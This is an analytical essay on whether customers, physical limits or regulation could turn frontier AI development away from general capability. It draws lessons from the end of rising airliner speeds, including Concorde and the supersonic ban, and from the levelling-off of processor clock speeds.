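# Which Market and Regulatory Forces Could Redirect AI Away from General Capability

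## What would it mean to redirect AI, and how often do industries change direction?

Frontier models are the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each new model tends to handle a wider range of tasks than the one before, including tasks nobody built it for. That range is its general capability, or generality, and developers have competed on it for several years. Other industries once competed on a single measure in much the same way, then stopped. Airliners stopped getting faster, processor clock speeds levelled off, and much of the West stopped ordering nuclear plants. The question is whether customers, courts, shortages or laws could redirect AI in a similar way.

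Suppose a developer has the money for one large project next year. If it wants a more general model, it trains a bigger one and tests it on the hardest problems it can find in mathematics, law and programming. If it wants a cheaper model, it looks for the smallest one that can do what last year's model could, and advertises the price per million tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure and price AI use. If it wants reliability, meaning a correct and safe result every time the system does the same kind of task, it might run ten thousand variants of one insurance claim through the system and delay the release until failures were rare enough. Finally, it might specialise, building a model for one task or field and accepting that the model is of little use for anything else.

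An industry's headline measure is the single performance figure by which people judge it, as they once judged airliners by cruising speed. AI has no exact equivalent, but the closest is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 stood at 126 on that scale in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, later put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. The overall score doesn't show how a model's abilities vary by subject. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. A high score also doesn't guarantee dependable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including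 the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Halt, slowdown and redirection

A sprinter who gives up running has stopped. If she trains as hard as before but improves by a hundredth of a second a year instead of a tenth, her progress has slowed. If she switches to the marathon, she has changed direction. She still runs as much, but her 100-metre times stop improving, so someone who saw only those times could not tell whether she had switched or retired.

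Redirection is a lasting move of research effort from an industry's headline measure to another goal. If that measure goes flat, the industry may have either halted or redirected its work, and only tracing where the money and engineers went can show which. A developer has not redirected its work if it delays a training run by two months and then resumes the same race, or if it changes its methods while pursuing the same measure. The second case matters for the recent history of AI.

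A move toward cheaper models need not be a move away from general capability, because a cheaper model can be just as general. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it level with the older GPT-6 Astra on a general index, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Sol answers the same range of questions as Astra. Epoch's table has many similar pairs. GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, scores about the same as the original GPT-4, released sixteen months earlier, and GPT-5.4 Nano, from March 2026, comes within a point of o3, which led the field in April 2025.

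Pursuing cheaper AI may not even shrink training runs. The newsletter AI Snake Oil pointed out in June 2024 that a smaller model needs more training to reach a given level of performance, so pressure to make models small increases training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 20 times as many operations to train as the first Llama model of roughly the same size. Within a company, efforts to make AI cheaper do compete with efforts to make it more general for staff, chips and money. But an industry that focused entirely on making AI cheaper would still be making general systems, and more people would have them. That would not be a success for anyone who wants AI to be less general. Specialisation is the only one of these goals that directly gives up generality.

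### Where the comparison with aviation comes from

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave the comparison its best-known form in *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers that he published on his site Idle Words. He asked his audience to imagine a Boeing engineer in 1965 who had seen airliner speeds rise from 170 kilometres an hour in his boyhood to nearly 1,000. The engineer would have expected routine supersonic travel by 2014, and perhaps a base on Mars. Instead, airliners in 2014 looked like the ones he knew and flew slightly slower.

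Cegłowski gave three reasons why aircraft stopped getting faster. Each gain in speed cost more than the last. Fast aircraft had side effects that people disliked, such as the sonic boom. And existing aircraft were good enough, since few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. He argued that all three reasons applied to computing. Heat was limiting processor speeds, life online had harmful social effects, and ordinary devices already did what their owners wanted, so manufacturers could focus on making them cheaper and more efficient. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

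That forecast has decades left to run, but his aside on AI has aged badly. He ridiculed the people who worried about it, offered a simulated worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art, and reported that serious researchers found progress "slow and linear". GPT-4 appeared less than nine years later, and the best score on Epoch's index has since risen by about 40 points. Cegłowski seems to have been reasoning about the measures computing had in 2014. People may well have had enough processor speed in their laptops, but the same industry found a new thing to compete on.

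AI Snake Oil applied the analogy to language models in the same June 2024 article, using clock speeds and aircraft speeds as examples of trends that stopped. In both cases, the newsletter argued, companies made what was "ultimately a business decision", and nothing in the earlier trend line indicated that it was coming. Five months later, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a similar case in the Taipei Times. She was responding to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models, which Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recount in *Is AI progress slowing down?* as coming from three news organisations in quick succession. Aviation, Olson wrote, "did not stall, it transformed", as aircraft became safer, more fuel-efficient and cheaper to run while their speed barely changed. A plateau in AI might likewise shift attention from capability to safety, and give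 businesses and regulators time to catch up.

The plateau did not come. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model two months before Olson's column appeared, and Olson mentions it as one of the new paths researchers were trying. The frontier gained 6 points a year on Epoch's index with the older kind of model and has gained 14 a year with reasoning models. Olson was right that developers were changing their methods but wrong about what would follow. Developers used the new methods to keep pursuing general capability.

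In July 2026 the AI researcher Colin Raffel took up Cegłowski's parable again in *When will language models be good enough?*, though he grants that parts of the talk have dated. His argument is about cost. He cites estimates by Epoch that the cost of training leading models grows roughly fivefold each year, and that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. If both trends held for two years, the leading training run would cost 25 times as much, while a developer content with today's level would need an eighth of today's computing. Raffel suggests that at some point the extra capability stops being worth the extra cost. He also retells a programmer's story of asking Claude Fable to fix a small fault in an app's display. The model built an elaborate framework for running the app and taking screenshots of it, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks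 a weaker model with the right tools would have done better.

This account is reasonable for tasks that models already do well, but it is weaker as a forecast because the comparison with flight may not hold. Crossing the Atlantic is a single task, and passengers who can do it in an afternoon have little need for further improvement. A more general model can do tasks that its predecessor could not do at all, so demand may not level off in the same way.

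There are some signs of the pressure that Olson and Raffel had in mind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the leading models now perform so similarly that competition is moving towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness. The same chapter records rapid gains in capability during 2025. Companies can compete for customers on some qualities while their researchers work on others for a long time, and so far the evidence for a shift is mostly about competition for customers.

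### How often progress on a measure stops

One analogy cannot show how common such changes are. That would take a large set of technologies and a count of how many levelled off and for how long. The research group AI Impacts has arguably begun to collect this data. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, covers eleven series of historical data. Heninger marked where each curve rose and where it lay flat, judging by eye, with no statistical test and no stated threshold for what counts as flat. He found 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years and ranging from 5 to 53.

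| Measure | Plateaus (start, length) | Did progress resume within the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Record altitude of a crewed craft | 1935, 16 years; 1970, 53 years | Yes after 1935; not after 1970 |
| Record land speed | 1909, 12 years; 1939, 24 years; 1970, 27 years | Yes, each time |
| Record height of a structure | 1963, 46 years | Yes |
| Record bridge span | 1937, 45 years | Yes |
| Record temperature for superconductors | 1988, 27 years | Yes |
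| Record light intensity | 1943, 17 years; 1976, 19 years | Yes, both times |
| Record fibre-optic performance (bandwidth times distance) | 1985, 5 years | Yes |
| Record particle accelerator energy | 1935, 5 years; 1960, 20 years | Yes, but these were slowdowns |
| Average fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940, 30 years | No |
| Average efficiency of steam power plants | 1933, 5 years; 1943, 5 years; 1960, 10 years | Yes twice; not after 1960 |
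| Average pulling force of locomotives | 1955, 10 years | Unclear |

Accelerator energy kept rising, though more slowly, so the accelerator entries should not be counted as plateaus. That leaves sixteen plateaus. Twelve ended within the period covered by the data, three lasted until the end of it, and the locomotive series stops too soon after its flat decade to tell whether the plateau ended.

One of the three, the longest plateau on the list, has since ended. According to NASA (2026), the crew of Artemis II passed Apollo 13's 1970 record of 248,655 miles from Earth on 6 April 2026. NASA expected them to reach about 252,756 miles, less than 2 per cent beyond a record that had stood for 56 years. A plateau can therefore end without progress returning to its earlier pace.

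So thirteen of sixteen plateaus ended, or about 80 per cent, but this share is not a reliable probability because of how the cases were collected. Three of the series come from a 1981 book whose data stop around 1970, which is why the tractors and steam plants have no recorded ending. The other eight come from an earlier AI Impacts project that searched for sudden jumps in technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this project covered 37 trends and found ten events that each delivered more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, a bounty and a search for abrupt-looking graphs, then picked measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily accessible data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* states that the result leans heavily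 towards jumps and that the aim was never to estimate frequencies. A commenter on the forum post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected on these grounds to drawing lessons from the same collection, and named computers, guns and mobile phones as technologies that developed without jumps.

The list probably over-represents plateaus that ended, because a technology that went flat and stayed flat gives nobody a jump to suggest. It also cannot show what share of technologies level off, since Heninger presents the eleven series as examples and each has at least one plateau or slowdown. Nor does it show how much effort went into a technology. Land speed did not increase for 24 years from 1939, and the curve would look the same whether the engineers had gone to war, moved to other work or tried and failed. The list therefore cannot show how often industries change direction,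 and each change has to be traced case by case.

The collection supports the more modest claim that measures that have climbed for decades sometimes stop, often for ten years or more, and that many start again. It does not imply that AI progress is due to stop. The shortest period of progress in the collection lasted five years, and Epoch's frontier trend begins only with GPT-4 in March 2023.

### Four possible causes

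Heninger lists possible explanations for the plateaus but does not match them to particular ones. They include physical limits, designs that cannot be improved further, changes in costs (when fuel is cheap, tractor makers have little reason to improve fuel efficiency), research effort going elsewhere, and regulation. Four causes are worth testing against cases to see what could redirect AI.

Physical limits make the next step impossible or too expensive, as heat threatened to do for faster processors. They affect every company at once, whether or not anyone agrees to them, but a new design can get around them. Demand is too weak when engineers could build a better product but too few customers would pay for it, which is how Cegłowski explains what happened to supersonic airliners such as Concorde. Demand can recover if the price falls or somebody finds a new use. Rules can forbid a product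 or add so much cost and delay that buyers choose something else, as people often say regulation has done to nuclear power. Rules apply only within the lawmaker's jurisdiction, and a later government can repeal them.

Agreement among rivals is the hardest of the four to find in the record, and Heninger's list has no separate entry for it. It would apply where each developer is willing to stop competing on generality if the others do, but continues because it expects they won't.

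## Why did passenger aircraft stop getting faster?

The Boeing 707, which entered airline service in 1958, cruised slightly faster than today's airliners. The next step was supersonic flight, but only two airliners have carried paying passengers faster than sound. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 made 55 passenger flights in 1977 and 1978. The British-French Concorde carried passengers at Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound, from 1976 to 2003, and nothing has replaced it. Some people blame the market, saying too few passengers would pay for speed. Others blame the United States, which banned civil supersonic flight over its land in 1973.

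### From treaty to retirement

The only binding agreement in this history, the treaty of 29 November 1962 in which Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, favoured speed. According to *Concorde Flies Passengers at Supersonic Speeds* (Haug, 2021), the treaty had no escape clause, and the project would probably have been cancelled if it had. Both governments wanted jobs, prestige and an aircraft industry that could compete with America's, and airline demand had little influence on their decision. Britain also hoped to prove itself a reliable partner at a time when France was keeping it out of the Common Market.

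The day after Pan Am took options on Concorde in June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would subsidise its own supersonic airliner. *Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016), a paper arguing for an end to the ban on supersonic flight over land, describes what went wrong. The government wanted an aircraft that could carry up to 300 passengers at Mach 3, while Concorde carried at most 128 at Mach 2. At Mach 3, friction with the air makes an airframe too hot for aluminium, and Boeing, which won the contract, never found a way to build one in titanium. Sonic booms were also a problem. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged up to eight a day over Oklahoma City for six months, until furious residents forced an early end to the tests.

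The American supersonic transport programme had cost nearly a billion dollars by the time Congress ended it, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in *Advice and Dissent*. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring its funds, as the roll-call database Voteview records, and in May it voted 58 to 37 against reviving the project. Airlines had by then ordered 122 of the aircraft, according to the Washington State history site HistoryLink. Those orders were not enough for Boeing to pay for the development itself.

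Concorde lasted longer because its sponsors could not easily leave. Haug puts the original development estimate at about £160 million and actual spending by the end of 1975 at just over £1 billion. Sixteen airlines at first held options on 74 aircraft. On 30 January 1973, Pan Am cancelled its options, and minutes later Trans World Airlines (TWA) announced that its managers would recommend letting theirs lapse. Other airlines followed, and only Air France and British Airways bought Concordes. Fourteen of the aircraft carried passengers.

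Pan Am and TWA, Concorde's two most important customers, pulled out eight months before the Arab-Israeli War began in October 1973, so the oil shock that followed can only have confirmed their decision. Accounts of Concorde still often blame the oil shock for these cancellations. Dourado and Hammond write that airlines cancelled "in droves" when the crisis hit, and Haug lists the rise in fuel prices after the war among the airlines' reasons.

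Time reported Pan Am's reasons the following week. The airline had lost $150 million since 1968 and did not want to ask its bankers for more money. A Concorde with spares cost $46 million, against $25 million for a Boeing 747 with about three times as many seats, so each seat cost roughly six times as much. Pan Am calculated that Concorde used two to three times as much fuel per passenger, and it expected fuel prices to soar. Time does not list the overland ban as a reason. The FAA did not make the ban final until later in 1973, but it had proposed it in 1970, so Pan Am may have taken it for granted.

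Concorde entered service on 21 January 1976 and never had a large network. In 1982 Air France dropped its flights from Paris to Washington and Mexico City, which were running half empty, while British Airways continued to fly 14 round trips a week between London and New York. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing all 109 people aboard and four on the ground. The two airlines grounded their fleets and later resumed flights. But demand for air travel fell after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and both airlines retired the aircraft in October 2003.

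### What speed costs

An aircraft's engines have to overcome drag, the resistance of the air. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, according to a 2011 Slate article, so flying 10 per cent faster takes 21 per cent more energy over the same distance (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). This holds if the aircraft's shape and the density of the air stay the same.

Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound (Mach 1) before the aircraft does. Lift then falls and drag rises sharply. Above Mach 1, the aircraft outruns the pressure changes it makes in the air, and these pile up into shock waves. The engines have to supply the energy in those waves for as long as the aircraft stays supersonic, and people on the ground hear the waves as a sonic boom.

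Designers can avoid some of this drag. Concorde cruised at 50,000 to 60,000 feet, where the air is thin, and had a long, narrow body. But a narrow body has little room for seats. The figures below for both aircraft come from *Supersonic Dream*, PBS classroom material for a documentary it showed in 2005, except for the last two rows, which are calculated from the others and a distance of 5,547 kilometres.

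| | Concorde | Boeing 747-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 2,160 | 826 |
| Passengers and crew | 109 | 423 |
| Average take-off mass (tonnes) | 185 | 340 |
| Fuel burned per hour (gallons) | 6,771 | 3,638 |
| Fuel burned per kilometre (gallons) | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Fuel per person, London to New York (gallons) | 160 | 58 |

Concorde used about 2.8 times as much fuel per person as the 747, which is within the range Pan Am had calculated. It was a much smaller aircraft and burned less fuel per kilometre in total, but about 30 per cent more for each tonne of take-off mass. Most of the difference per person arose because designing for speed left less room and weight for passengers. Concorde took off with 1.7 tonnes of aircraft, fuel and load for every person aboard, compared with 0.8 tonnes for the 747.

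Fuel also explains why ordinary jets slowed down. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009), the aeronautics professor Mark Drela compares the 707, which cruised at 525 knots (about 970 kilometres an hour), with airliners in 2009, which cruised at 480 to 510. Newer engines have large front fans, which produce the same thrust by moving more air at a lower speed. They save fuel but work best on a somewhat slower aircraft. Flying slower also allows less sharply swept wings, which make the aircraft lighter and cheaper. No sonic boom law applied to these aircraft, so the ban cannot explain why they became slower.

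### Who would pay for the hours

A faster flight is worth buying if the time it saves is worth more to the traveller than the extra fare. The break-even value of an hour is the extra fare divided by the hours saved.

Most of the 1973 figures here come from Time's report. A first-class return ticket between New York and Paris cost $888 in the high season, and Pan Am thought it might have to charge up to 20 per cent, or $178, more for Concorde. The flight would take four hours instead of seven, saving six hours on the round trip. A first-class passenger would therefore pay about $30 for each hour saved. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would earn that much per hour on a salary of about $60,000, which was high at the time but not unusual in a first-class cabin.

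An economy passenger might have paid $400 for a return ticket. Concorde would have cost this passenger $666 more, or $111 for each hour saved. Earning $111 an hour meant a salary of about $220,000 a year in 1973 money, and almost nobody in economy class made that much.

Suppose that 1,000 people a day fly from one city to the other, that 50 of them travel first class, and that half of those 50 value an hour at more than $30. Concorde would get 25 passengers a day, less than a quarter of its seats. Even if everyone in first class switched, it would fly half empty. The airline would also be taking these passengers from its own 747s, where they had been paying the highest fares. These proportions are invented, but Pan Am's planners similarly feared that the time saved would appeal only to "a few flush playboys and expense-account executives".

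The test became harder to pass once Concorde was in service. Dourado and Hammond put its average transatlantic return fare at more than $15,000 in 2016 dollars. If a business-class ticket cost $5,000, Concorde passengers paid an extra $10,000 to save six hours, or nearly $1,700 an hour. Some travellers or their employers were willing to pay this, but there were enough of them for only a few routes.

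Each increase in speed also saves less time than the one before. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour takes nearly 14 hours from London to New York. Doubling its speed saves seven hours, doubling it again saves three and a half, and a third doubling, to about Mach 3, saves less than two. Later doublings are also more expensive. These shrinking time savings support Cegłowski's claim that existing aircraft were good enough, and they would have occurred regardless of the law on sonic booms.

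### The Sonic Cruiser

Both the market and regulation worked against Concorde, so its history cannot fully separate their effects. Boeing's Sonic Cruiser comes closer to isolating the market's effect, because it would have flown below the speed of sound, where the supersonic ban did not apply. Boeing proposed it in March 2001 as a 250-seat airliner that would fly at Mach 0.95 to 0.98, or 15 to 20 per cent faster than its 777. According to Flight International, it would have used about as much fuel as a 777 and saved two hours on transatlantic flights. The two-hour figure seems too high, since flying a seven-hour route 15 to 20 per cent faster saves only about an hour.

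Airlines liked Boeing's Sonic Cruiser at first. The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper* reports that the heads of Continental and Virgin Atlantic hoped to charge business travellers more for the time saved. Then the dot-com bust reduced business travel, and the attacks of 11 September pushed the industry into crisis. US airlines lost more than $7 billion in 2001. Boeing offered airlines a choice between the Sonic Cruiser and a design that used the same technology to fly at ordinary speed with operating costs 15 to 20 per cent lower. They preferred the second design. Boeing shelved the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002 and developed the other design into the 787.

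Their choice makes sense given how much passengers would pay to save an hour. Suppose an airline spends $500 to carry one passenger across the Atlantic in a Boeing 767, the older model that both designs were meant to replace. The Sonic Cruiser would have cost about the same per passenger and arrived an hour earlier, while the slower design would have saved $75 to $100. The Sonic Cruiser was the better choice only if passengers, including everyone in economy class, would pay on average at least $75 to $100 more to arrive an hour sooner.

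The test is imperfect, partly because airlines made the choice during a terrible slump. Alan Mulally, who ran Boeing's airliner business, said he had never seen a recession and terrorism combine to hit the industry so hard. Airbus also called the design unrealistic, and the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia still had doubts about its technology, although he thought the economics mattered more. In a boom, airlines might have taken the risk. But Boeing did not revive the Sonic Cruiser after the slump ended, which suggests airlines had more lasting reasons to prefer low costs.

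This was redirection in the strict sense, because the work continued with a different goal. Norris, reporting for Flight International, quotes Mulally as saying that the "vast majority of resources" would move to the efficient design, while small studies of the faster one continued. Boeing also kept much of what it had learned. Nearly all of the nine suppliers it had announced for the Sonic Cruiser were experts in lightweight composite materials. Boeing expected those materials to make the new aircraft lighter, and the research did end up saving fuel.

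### How much did the ban matter?

The 1973 rule forbade civil aircraft to exceed Mach 1 over the United States without special permission, however quiet they were. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. A 1978 rule also prohibited flights to and from US airports from causing booms along the coast. Many other countries had their own bans. Airlines could still fly Concorde at supersonic speed from New York to London, but not to Los Angeles.

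The ban on supersonic flight over land closed off a large market. Dourado and Hammond count nearly seven domestic passenger flights in the United States for every international one, though they accept that a large supersonic airliner might only have made sense from coast to coast. Their main argument is about business jets. A new technology often begins as an expensive product for a few rich buyers, whose money pays for cheaper versions. The natural first supersonic product is a business jet, and business jets fly about 75 per cent of their miles over land. They argue that by closing that market, the ban stopped manufacturers from ever learning to build supersonic aircraft cheaply.

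There is some evidence that the ban on supersonic flight over land reduced demand for supersonic business jets. In one survey, most business-jet operators put their chance of buying one at zero with the ban in place and at 50 per cent without it. Market studies forecast sales from 180 jets in ten years to 600 in twenty. Several of those studies came from companies that hoped to build the jets, and a stated intention to buy is much weaker evidence than an order. Still, it is plausible that few people would pay extra for a supersonic jet that had to fly at ordinary speed on most trips.

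Dourado later went further in Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight*, where he suggests that without the ban airliners might now cruise at nearly Mach 4. That seems unlikely, because Boeing had failed to build a Mach 3 airframe before the ban existed, even with the government paying most of the bill. He also points out that the FAA justified the ban in 1970 with a forecast that 500 to 800 supersonic airliners would be flying by 1990 even if they could not fly supersonically over land. He thinks the forecast's failure shows how much harm the ban did, but it could equally show that the FAA had badly overestimated what passengers would pay. The ban never closed the route between London and New York, where demand for Concorde was strongest, yet British Airways was the only airline that ever flew Concorde on it.

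In their joint paper, Dourado and Hammond are more careful, concluding that the ban was probably fatal to a private successor but "merely contributed" to Concorde's failure. That seems about right. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, gives a similar account in *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*. It describes Concorde as uneconomic from the start and blames the ban for the lack of supersonic business jets. It also claims that it could sell more than 1,000 of its own airliners even if they made no overland flights. If so, a manufacturer with good enough technology does not need the ban to end.

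### Repeal, and how long a redirection lasts

President Trump signed an executive order on 6 June 2025 that told the FAA to repeal the ban. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) notes that the order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit, allowing aircraft to fly supersonically over land if the boom raised air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot.

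The law firm DLA Piper (2026) still described the proposal as pending on 25 August, eight days after the public comment period closed, and the FAA does not appear to have issued a final rule since. A bill with a similar aim passed the House of Representatives in March 2026 and was waiting for the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026).

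Even if the rule becomes final, it will not allow another Concorde to fly over land at full speed. NASA data cited in the Heritage Foundation's *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again* put Concorde's boom at 1.94 pounds per square foot, which is nearly 18 times the proposed limit. The FAA expects the first operators to use a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends shock waves upwards. If the aircraft is high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. At 35,000 feet this works up to about Mach 1.2. The aircraft company Boom demonstrated the technique in February 2025, and claims in *Breaking the Sound Barrier Again* that it would cut a flight from Los Angeles to Washington from 4 hours 35 minutes to 3 hours 15. A passenger who values an hour at $100 would pay about $133 extra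 to save those 80 minutes.

The FAA still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and it does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification of a new aircraft because of this rule alone. Manufacturers would then have to finish their aircraft and persuade airlines to buy them. Research never stopped completely, but it was small in scale, and the industry was not competing on speed. NASA worked on a 300-seat supersonic airliner from the mid-1980s and has since built the X-59 to test quieter sonic booms.

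Excluding Concorde and the Tu-144, airliner speeds have been flat or falling for 68 years, more than three times the average length of the plateaus Heninger collected. The ban has lasted for 53 of them. Repealing it would remove one obstacle, but airlines would still have to pay for the extra fuel and find enough passengers who valued the time saved. A law that turned AI developers away from general capability might not last as long if customers still wanted more general models. Developers would have good reason to lobby for its repeal, after which they could immediately resume building them.

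## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising?

Unlike most airline passengers, computer buyers were willing to pay for more speed, and they did so for decades. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps, or cycles, it completes per second. One megahertz (MHz) is a million cycles per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. According to Hennessy (2019), clock speeds rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz over about 40 years. Much of that rise came in a single decade. Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 MHz in 1993, personal computers reached 1 GHz in March 2000, and by November 2002 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.06 GHz, 46 times the first Pentium's clock speed. Another decade at that rate would have taken clock speeds past 140 GHz. Instead, the fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

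People bought computers with faster clocks because they ran existing programs faster. Most software carried out one instruction after another, so a faster clock sped it up without anyone rewriting it. Clock speed was an imperfect measure of performance, since a 2 GHz chip that completes two instructions per cycle does as much work as a 4 GHz chip that completes one. But it was a single number that fitted on an advertisement, and Intel, the largest chipmaker, built its business around raising it. Kirkpatrick (2004) described the company that February as "obsessed with building faster and faster microprocessors", three months before Intel cancelled its next microprocessor.

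### Why faster chips got too hot

A processor is made of transistors, tiny switches that engineers wire together into gates, the circuits that carry out logic. Whenever a gate switches, it charges or discharges the wires attached to it, and the energy ends up as heat. Fuller and Millett (2011), in *The Future of Computing Performance*, a report for the US National Academies, give the power used by each square millimetre of chip as:

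power per square millimetre = N × C × V² × f

N is the number of gates in that area, C is each gate's capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Because the formula squares the voltage, cutting the voltage by 10 per cent saves 19 per cent of the power.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. With each new generation of chips, transistors typically shrank by a factor of 1.4 in length and width. The table shows the effects of one such step, first with the voltage lowered as Dennard described and then with the voltage fixed.

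| | Voltage falls | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per square millimetre (N) | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each gate (C) | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock speed (f) | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage squared (V²) | ÷ 2 | no change |
| Power per square millimetre | no change | × 2 |

Each gate takes up half the area (1.4 × 1.4 is about 2), so twice as many fit. Shorter wires reduce capacitance and smaller gates switch faster, and the effects of these two changes on power cancel out. In the first column, the lower voltage makes up for the extra gates. Nothing makes up for them in the second column, so a 65-watt chip that stayed the same size would use 130 watts after one step and 260 after two. Fuller and Millett put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts.

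Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current even when they are switched off. A transistor switches off by raising an energy barrier that blocks current, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross it. The barrier's height depends on the transistor's threshold voltage. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, and so little current leaked that designers could ignore it. But each cut of 100 millivolts lets about ten times as much current through, so halving the threshold to 400 would multiply the leakage by about 10,000. By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, which Intel was introducing in 2004, leakage had begun to affect the whole chip's power use, and designers almost stopped lowering the threshold. A transistor's speed depends on the gap between its threshold and its supply voltage, so they could no longer lower the supply voltage much either.

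In practice, voltage still fell a little. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* covers this milder case, in which the energy per switch halves with each generation instead of falling by a factor of 2.8. Doubling the number of transistors then uses up that saving, so the clock speed has to stay the same.

Competition over clock speed had made the heat problem worse. During the 1990s designers raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved, by splitting each instruction into shorter stages. A signal could pass through 60 to 90 standard gates per cycle in the late 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003 or 2004. In Fuller and Millett's comparison, which adjusts for the difference in transistors, the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as Intel's earlier 486 but used 23 times as much power. If the industry had cared less about clock speed, it would probably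 have reached the heat limit later.

### Intel cancels Tejas

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its next desktop processor, which was due in 2005, and Jayhawk, a related server chip. It planned to bring forward its dual-core chips instead, which have two processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon. According to eWeek, Intel's spokesman Bill Kircos said that quick progress on dual-core chips had made Tejas and Jayhawk unnecessary. IT World Canada reported that he also denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had anything to do with the decision.

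That denial is hard to believe. MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quotes a New York Times report that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* links the cancellation of Tejas to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency chips with the 90-nanometre process. CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* reports that Tejas would have used around 100 watts.

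InternetNews' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* reported that Intel moved the engineers to other projects. Later in 2004, Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Its marketing had to change too. In CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors*, Intel marketing manager Jeff Austin concedes that clock speed had historically been among the main selling points, and lists dual cores and larger on-chip memories among the new ones. In 2005, Intel began promoting performance per watt. The Core 2 Duo, which replaced the Pentium 4 line in 2006, did more work at a lower clock speed and used less power.

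Two slow cores can match one fast core while using less power, provided the work can be divided between them. Across Intel's designs from the 486 to the Pentium 4, power consumption rose roughly as performance raised to the exponent 1.73, after Fuller and Millett adjusted for better transistors. A core with half the performance would therefore need about 30 per cent of the power, and two of them would need about 60 per cent. But a program in which every step needs the result of the last would run at half speed on these cores, because it could use only one at a time.

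In eWeek's *Intel Firms Up Dual-Core Plans*, Intel president Paul Otellini predicted that extra cores would raise performance tenfold every four years, up from threefold. Software turned out to be an obstacle. The National Research Council (2011) found that developers could keep two or even four cores busy by giving each a separate task, but that most had not learned to split a single task across cores.

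Intel could have built Tejas, and in that sense the newsletter AI Snake Oil was right to call the end of rising clock speeds a business decision. But because of physical limits, each further gain in clock speed required a lot more power. Some of Intel's main rivals had already turned to multiple cores, without needing a law or an agreement. There is also little sign that customers had lost interest in faster computers, since Intel was still promising them more performance.

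### What kept growing

The engineer Karl Rupp maintains a dataset of processors that goes back to 1971. His chart *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020) tracks their transistor counts, clock speeds, power, numbers of cores and single-thread performance (how fast they run a program that uses one core). Clock speed and power level off in the mid-2000s, just as the number of cores starts to climb, while transistor counts keep rising as before. The Pentium 4 that Intel released in early 2004 had 125 million transistors. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* lists AMD's Epyc server processors, released in 2017, at 19 billion, about 150 times as many.

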